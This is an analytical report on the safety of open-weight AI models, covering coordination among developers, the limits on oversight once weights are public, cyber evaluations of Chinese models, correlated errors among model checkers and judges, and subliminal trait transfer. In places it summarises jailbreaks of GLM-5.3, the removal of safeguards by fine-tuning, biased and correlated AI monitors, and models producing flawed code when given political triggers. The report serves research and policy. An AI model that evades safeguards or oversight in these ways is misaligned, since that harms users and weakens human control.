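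Followers may also affect safety by reducing other developers' revenue. A company that loses customers to a free model has less to spend, including on safety research, and may want to release its next model sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a model for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. That is plausible, but it applies to competition in general, and there is little evidence that open releases in particular have changed any developer's safety work. A study could compare how long closed developers spent testing their models before and after a release such as DeepSeek R1, but it would have to separate the effect of R1 from that of closed models launched in the same months.

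Eliminating competition wouldn't solve the whole problem either. According to the report, many harms from AI fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Even a monopolist would therefore have too little reason to prevent them.

### Can a small group agree to slow down?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most capable AI so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

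At the end of the month, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) joined a White House agreement called the Accord on Super Intelligence. Having few participants made an agreement possible, since getting six companies to agree is surely easier than getting sixty. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and covers safety controls and audits without limiting the speed of development. Gan calculates that even if every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing capacity, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies would also race harder.

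Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law for frontier developers with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A law depends less on agreement among companies than a voluntary deal does, so the number of developers matters less, and the size of their lead over developers the law doesn't cover matters more. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights. If Moonshot kept its pace while American companies waited 90 days, it could close most or all of that gap. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the danger, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and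 the wait would apply only before certain steps. Still, it suggests that coordination among a few American companies can gain only limited time unless Chinese developers take part.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may support regulation because limits that apply to all of them reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But critics mentioned by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

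Both interpretations could be right about the same law. If each developer had to pay $5 million for outside testing, the cost would rise by 3% for a company that spends $170 million on training a model, but by 50% for one that spends $10 million on adapting a public model. A law that covers only the most capable models would avoid much of this problem but would leave the others unchecked. Voluntary agreements carry a different risk: rivals that meet to discuss how fast to develop products could also end up limiting competition. Gan therefore distinguishes agreements on pace and safety from agreements on prices or output.

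### The dangers of relying on a few companies

The models of racing mostly deal with accidents and cover little of what a company might do with a powerful AI that works as intended. Bostrom uses "the political problem" to mean the problem of ensuring that whoever controls such a system uses it for the common good. He quotes Musk's early argument for OpenAI, that if everyone has AI, no small group can use it to dominate the rest.

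Government oversight could also be weaker if a few companies dominate. Regulators would depend on those companies for expertise and access to the models, and might hesitate to stop a company whose systems ran public services. With more developers, a regulator can compare one company's account of the risks with another's, hire staff from several companies, and threaten to close one without threatening the whole industry. Outside researchers who have the weights can also check some claims themselves.

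Whether this outweighs the danger of a close race depends on what one bad developer can do. Under the earlier assumption that each developer has a 5% chance of behaving badly, the chance of disaster rises from 5% with one developer to 14% with three if any one of them can cause a disaster that the others can't prevent. If the others can prevent it, disaster requires all of them to behave badly, and the chance with three developers is about 0.01%.

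The second calculation is the strongest argument for many developers, but it depends on the developers being independent. Bostrom doubts they would be, because openness makes it easier for them to use the same code and algorithms, so their systems could share the same flaw. He also worries about technologies in which attack is easier than defence, such as engineered microbes. If one of these is misused through one irresponsible developer, a hundred responsible developers may be unable to undo the damage. Competitors and courts have a better chance of limiting the damage from abuses such as rigging a market or spying on customers.

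Open release may not spread power very evenly, either. Bostrom expects computing capacity to matter more if everyone has the same algorithms, which favours governments and companies that are already rich. A small business can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it doesn't have the chips to run a million copies. Openness is therefore better protection against a company with a secret method than against one that owns most of the chips.

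Customers also depend on decisions they can't influence. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models worldwide after a US export directive. Anyone who had built a product on either model had to switch to another. Even a customer with several suppliers could have lost access to all their models if every supplier was American and the directive had covered them too. Organisations that had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using their copies. That protects customers from a sudden loss, but it also means nobody can recall a dangerous model.

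## What can overseers still see and stop once the weights are public?

After releasing a closed model, a developer can still watch for misuse, block accounts, tighten safeguards, report incidents with evidence from its own logs, and recall the model if it proves dangerous. Publishing the weights removes much of this control, but some remains because many people who use a large open-weight model still go through a host.

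| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | The developer can examine all use | Each seller can examine use of its own service, but private copies are out of sight |
| Block a user | The developer can close the account | A seller can close the account, but the user can go to another host or run a private copy |
| Change safeguards | The change reaches every customer | The change reaches only the developer's own service and new downloads |
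| Withdraw the model | The developer can switch it off everywhere | The developer can close its own service and download page, but copies keep working |
| Report incidents | The developer can report what it sees | Sellers can report what they see, but misuse of a private copy may come to light only through its victims |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the developer's powers as permanently lost once the weights are out. That is right for private copies but too strong for people who use a host, which can log requests, screen them and close accounts. But hosts don't have to do any of this. DeepInfra, for example, has a policy of retaining no customer data, so it would have little to review after an attack.

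How much hosts can help overseers depends on the size of the model. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro's three trillion weights take up about 3,000 gigabytes. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it takes up about 320 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so one server can run GLM-5.3, while K3.1 Pro needs at least five.

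Anyone who has the weights can remove most of a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publication, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported.

A closed developer's powers have limits too. Banning accounts didn't prevent the large-scale distillation of Claude that Anthropic alleges. Withdrawing a model works quickly but can affect many more users than intended. The US export directive of June 2026 applied only to foreign users of two Claude models, but Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If Anthropic had already published the weights,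 the same order could not have disabled the copies people had downloaded.

### What the House committees found

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and called the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

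The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) from the House Select Committee on China is a political document, written to persuade. Its two Republican chairmen announced it under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. They compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace, and recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems. Some of their evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't check it.

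The committees' finding about tracing is the most convincing. A company that downloads a model can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees say the public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 was based on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it. Tracing payments doesn't help much either, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The same difficulty would arise with American open-weight models, so the finding concerns open release at least as much as it concerns China.

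The committees also say that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year. This is weaker evidence of use, because a downloaded model may serve millions of customers or never run. CSET points out that public sites such as Hugging Face help to track derivatives and that a few organisations make most of the popular base models, so regulators could concentrate on those. But derivatives are often tested less rigorously than their base models, and a model that a company adapts privately doesn't appear on any public site.

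Answers from DoorDash and Airbnb make dependence look less serious than the Huawei comparison suggests. DoorDash's six-month estimate covered only one model, and the company said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on American servers, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS.

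### The attack on South Korean banks

The committees' main example of misuse is a series of hacks of South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that at least seven institutions lost the personal data of at least 68,000 people. The committees say the attacker used a Chinese automated security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

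*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports a more complicated account from the security company CrowdStrike, which found that the attacker had used the tool, ARTEX, with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The case shows that criminals find open-weight models useful, but it doesn't show that these break-ins depended on them, because Grok is a closed model.

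It also shows why it matters how an attacker gets access to a model. xAI, or any company that sold the attacker access to DeepSeek's model, could search its logs and close the account. If the attacker ran GLM-5.3 on a private server, investigators would have to find that server first.

### Are the claims about hacking ability right?

The chairmen also write that people can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They rely on two assessments of GLM-5.3, one from an American developer, evidently Anthropic, and the other from NIST, the US standards agency. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that the model could build complete exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws, without human help. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model with this ability,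 when it announced the model in April.

Since Anthropic sells a competing product, the independent tests are worth more. They agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance but mostly leave it further behind than the chairmen suggest:

- NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.
- Japan's AI safety institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
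- The security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, a record for an openly available model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported.
- Epoch AI put it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

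Epoch AI's estimate contradicts the chairmen's claim fairly directly. The chairmen have a better case on building exploits alone, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about four months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous model, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The gap has narrowed, but six months is still a reasonable estimate. That is also how long banks and hospitals have to prepare, and it may never have been long enough to be safe.

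Tests of earlier models show more clearly what these abilities amount to. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a full attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, compared with 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did somewhat better than GLM-5.2 but never gained full control of the target program, which the strongest models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

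The two institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a well-run company would be much harder to attack, though a small company with poor security may not be.

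The American models in these tests had some protections switched off so that the institutes could measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the protected versions. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is several months behind than from the closed leader. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. Government testers found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either.

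Some results were more favorable to the Chinese models. In CAISI's tests, no publicly known attack, such as hiding instructions in an email, hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. It also seemed to withstand custom-made attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than the closed American ones.

### What outsiders can learn from the weights

CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the model from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that the setup worked. Another laboratory can repeat the tests on exactly the same model years later, whereas a closed developer may have changed or retired its model by then. The British and American institutes tested K3 before Moonshot had published the weights, and they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

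Having the weights also lets researchers test a model without the service around it. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek R1 on its own machines, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request had no political references. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental effect of training than deliberate sabotage. The House committees cite such research as a reason to distrust Chinese models, but the research would have been much harder if DeepSeek had kept the weights private.

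Some research is impossible through a paid service, because customers see only a model's text and not the calculations behind it. For example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced this effect in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and found a pattern in its internal calculations that accompanied the bad behaviour. When they removed the pattern from versions fine-tuned on different harmful examples, most of the bad behaviour disappeared. That suggests a possible way to detect or correct the problem, although the method may not work as well on much larger models.

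Businesses gain some oversight of the models they run. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep patients' records from the developer, log every answer and test updates before using them. But it has to install safety fixes itself and may not hear about flaws that researchers discover later.

Public weights mainly help overseers find problems. A researcher who finds a flaw in a closed model can tell one company, which can fix it for everybody. If the model is open-weight, careful users can use the discovery to protect themselves, but attackers also learn where to look.

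### How much harm does one release add?

A model that can help with an attack doesn't necessarily make attacks more common. Criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and older models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore argued that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would happen without it:

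marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

They proposed assessing the marginal risk of open models in six steps: specify the threat, estimate the existing harm, list the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the harm, assess how easily new defences could deal with the added harm, and state the assumptions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image generators had clearly made that problem worse. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed hadn't compared the risk from open models with the risk that already existed.

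The answer on hacking has changed since then. A simulated network attack used to require 20 hours of an expert's time. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. Some criminals who could never have hired an expert can afford hundreds of attempts. The first open-weight model to reach a new level of hacking ability can therefore add substantial risk, and GLM-5.3 probably did.

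The baseline has also risen, which makes each later release look safer. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies, and 20 succeed with existing tools. If a new open-weight model raises that to 50, its marginal risk is 30 break-ins. If a slightly weaker model had already raised the figure to 45, the new one would add only five. If the same increase came from six successive releases, each adding five, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, although the releases together more than doubled the number of break-ins.

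The test still works if a regulator applies it to the whole series of releases as well as to each one. The regulator also has to consider timing. If another developer would have published an equally capable model three months later, the release brought the harm forward by three months, which matters a lot if defenders needed those months to fix their software.

Open release also helps defenders, but only to the extent that it gives them capabilities they couldn't already get elsewhere. When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, American closed models refused to help, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that a ransomware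 gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Some defenders also had access to a better model than an open-weight one months earlier, when Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Open release adds most for defenders that closed developers' safeguards block, like Hugging Face, and for small organisations that aren't selected for such access.

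### Protection before publication

A developer can do little once the weights are public, so it has to take most of its precautions before then. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. Two weeks is enough to find some urgent problems and warn the people affected, but many organisations take longer to install a fix.

A developer can also test its model as a hostile user might. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered below its threshold for high risk. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but not by enough to advance the frontier.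 OpenAI treated these results as support for release, an example of marginal-risk reasoning. However, the test shows only what OpenAI's staff managed in 2025, and outsiders with better methods may later get more out of the same weights.

The remaining option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the material and then received protective training.

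However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering does less when a model can search the web. The experiment also used small models and a subject that depends heavily on knowing particular facts. Hacking depends more on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that explanation. The company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and the score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48. The published model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced.

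A larger cut would probably have made the model worse at finding and repairing flaws, work that programmers and security teams pay for. If only one developer makes such a cut, it may lose those customers to a rival, and attackers can still download the rival's model.

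## What follows when many systems are built on the same few models?

A customer can choose between Cursor's Composer 2 and another company's tool built on Kimi K2.5, but both products started from the same weights. Other products were trained on answers from the same teacher model, or on much of the same public text. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 150,000 published derivatives, so a weakness in one release can reappear in many products.

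Building many systems on the same few models matters for safety because people often rely on one system to catch another's mistakes. A hospital that buys a second AI system to check the first is protected only against mistakes the second doesn't also make.

### When a second check adds little

Suppose two AI checkers look for errors in computer code and each misses 10% of them. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss an error is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, together they still miss 10%, and the second checker has added nothing. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

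P(both miss) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs of leading models. At that correlation, if two models each miss 10% of errors, 4.5% of errors get past both.

Programs can fail together even when they have little in common except the task. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program. In the repeat, coding agents running 23 AI models wrote it in three programming languages, and 48 programs passed a screening test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

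Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. Correlated checkers are therefore worth having, but multiplying their failure rates together underestimates how often they will all fail at once.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on most right answers. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.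 More accurate models had more errors in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two checkers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. If they match in 91% of cases, they exceed chance by 9 points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Comparing only models from different developers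 excludes many closely related models, although some developers may have trained their models on one another's outputs.

Kohli tested how much independence is left in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

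k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The nine judges on Kohli's panel were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%) and far below the 94% Kohli calculated for independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items.

Some of this agreement may only mean that certain questions are hard for everyone. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for question difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the excess agreement disappeared or turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models looks like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added other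 companies' models.

Kohli avoided this problem by using disagreement among people as the measure of difficulty, and found that difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. This makes shared blind spots a likely part of the explanation, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the questions people find hard aren't always the ones models find hard.

### When one model marks another's work

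Developers use models to grade other models' answers, both to compare products and to choose training data. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and it remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a much larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

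In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated favouritism from quality more carefully by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. They collected 9,312 judgments from four open-weight model families, and no model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers received 62% support from the Qwen judge and 54% from the other three. Across the four families, the advantage from a same-family judge ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of it seems to come from judges' tendency to favour text that is predictable to them.

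The order of the answers was a bigger problem, as the judge chose a different winner in 55% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model should probably avoid using a closely related model to grade it, but choosing an unrelated judge won't make the grades reliable.

### Can hidden traits pass through training data?

A shared origin can also affect what one model learns from another's outputs. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that might refer to the trait, then trained a student model on the numbers. The student named owls as its favourite animal more often than a student trained on numbers from an uninstructed teacher. They also reported the effect for misaligned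 behaviour.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights. Their explanation is that when teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher on one subject also makes it more like the teacher on others.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect but found that its strength varied between models. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named Trump in 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. The researchers couldn't repeat the main experiments on OpenAI's models because the fine-tuning service was no longer available.

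Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights and usually faded when the student's opening instructions differed from those in training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then produced the effect while training all the weights of a much smaller model. They also produced it between models with different starting weights, so a common base isn't necessary. It does make transfer through numbers much stronger, as their results for small Pythia models show:

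| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student's preference exceeded every control's | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| The order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found weaker transfer between different models, apparently because the signal depends partly on features specific to each model.

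Tang and colleagues trained student models on a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word, and found that sharing a base model with the teacher did not consistently help traits pass to the student. Anyone with a model's weights can train another model this way, so publishing weights could spread traits to unrelated models too. Most of the experiments tested preferences for animals in very small models. They show that hidden traits can spread, but give little idea of how often dangerous ones do.

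### How much of the similarity comes from open release?

Open release is most directly responsible for shared mistakes when separate companies' products contain slightly altered versions of the same weights. Kim and colleagues' results include a Llama vision model and the Llama text model it was probably built on. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. One pair from one company can't show what is typical, but it suggests that further training can leave a model's mistakes largely unchanged.

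Most of the measured similarity between models has causes other than shared weights. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Hugging Face data, when two models from different companies and with different architectures both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time on average. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture added 7.6. Even the architecture figure doesn't measure the effect of shared weights, because developers can train two models with the same architecture separately.

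Kohli found that pairs of models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, two closed models with no known weights in common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and models from the same family weren't detectably more alike.

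The best evidence that origin matters more comes from Jo and colleagues. In the Hugging Face data, they found two clusters of models that differences in subject skills couldn't explain. The clusters seemed to reflect who contributed the models, which families they belonged to and how they were trained. Closed models are also alike, so much of the similarity would probably remain if nobody published weights. Similar training text and methods are plausible causes. Open release may add to the similarity by spreading methods and providing outputs for distillation, but developers distill closed models too.

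A free model's effect on variety also depends on what companies would have done without it. Suppose ten companies build applications on one free model. If each would have trained its own, the free model has reduced variety. If all ten would have paid for the same closed model, they would have shared weights anyway, and the free model gives them more ways to differ. The second case is probably more common among application makers, because few could afford to train a large model.

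### Is sameness always harmful?

Hiring is a common example of the danger, because an applicant whom one model rejects may face the same model at every other employer. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions, with each employer interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When the employers used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

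The results changed when each employer could hire only one person. If employers used the same model, applicants who got offers had more to choose from and ended up in jobs they liked better. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people who could send many applications. Employers did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with the latest models from several companies. Those models made more similar errors than a random selection but were more accurate.

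*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out everywhere. If 30 employers have one job each and 60 people apply, 30 people go without a job whichever models the employers use. But if every employer keeps using the same model, the same people may go without one each time.

### Studying and repairing a common base

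Researchers can study a common base once and learn something about all the models built on it. If 100 products share a base and a thorough test costs $1 million, testing the base instead of every product saves $99 million, although each maker still has to check what its own fine-tuning changed. Fully open models make such research even easier. Pythia, which Lambert lists among the key open models for research, comes in versions that vary the starting weights and data order, which let Tang and colleagues separate the effects of the two. They also found that some versions meant to have different starting weights did not, and trained replacements.

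The developer of an open base model can repair a flaw at the source, but the repair reaches only the products whose makers adopt the new version. Adopting it can be expensive. Cursor, for example, would have to repeat much of its heavy additional training on a repaired Kimi. If 100 makers each had a product built on the same base and 60 moved to the repaired version within a year, the other 40 products would still have the flaw, which attackers could by then read about. A closed developer can repair every product at once, but a bad update would also reach all of them.

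### Making models that differ

Open weights also let people make models that a single paid service wouldn't offer. A bank can fine-tune an open model on its own fraud cases. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations similarly argued that open weights help customers adapt models and keep control of the knowledge they build, according to a summary by Xu and colleagues.

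Access to base models may be particularly useful for building systems that differ from one another. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training a base model differently might therefore produce more distinctive mistakes, although their study didn't test this.

Even modest variety among models can reduce error. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. Teams of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams that used just one of them, but no mixture did better than the most accurate model. A buyer who wants a second system as a check can measure its value by giving both systems the same known errors and counting how many they both miss.

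## How can rules reach many developers at once?

A safety agency with the staff to examine 20 models a year could test the major releases of five developers. OpenRouter had listed models from 85 developers by December 2025, so the same agency could test one model from each about every four years. Testing the 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen would take it 7,500 years. Many developers are small or work in countries where the agency has no authority. A workable rule therefore has to single out the few models that could do the most harm, or apply to companies that many developers depend on, such as hosts and chip suppliers.

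### What compliance costs a newcomer

Safety paperwork and testing can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. In the earlier entry calculation, four companies could break even by adapting a free model. Each spent $10 million, and together they had an even chance of sharing $80 million. If a rule adds a fixed cost of F million dollars, the number of companies that can break even is

n = 40 / (10 + F), rounded down

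With F at 5, the number falls from four to two. With F above 30, nobody enters.

Rules can also help newcomers. A bank may refuse to buy from an unknown start-up that has no safety documents, and one recognised set of documents could replace a separate questionnaire from every customer.

Little direct evidence shows which effect is larger. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance concerns as a challenge with open models. The figure was 20% in Western Europe and Israel and 27% in North America, so the survey gives no sign that stricter European law deters developers. But the question combined three concerns, and respondents were more often people who use models than companies that train them.

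### Thresholds in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both sort developers mainly by how much computing power they used for training, because a regulator can estimate that before anyone tests the model. The lowest threshold comes from guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025.

| Law | Training computation | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ operations | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
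| EU, model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | The above, plus notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| California, large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | The above, plus publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

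The usual estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Meta trained all 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's line for systemic risk and below California's. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, below both.

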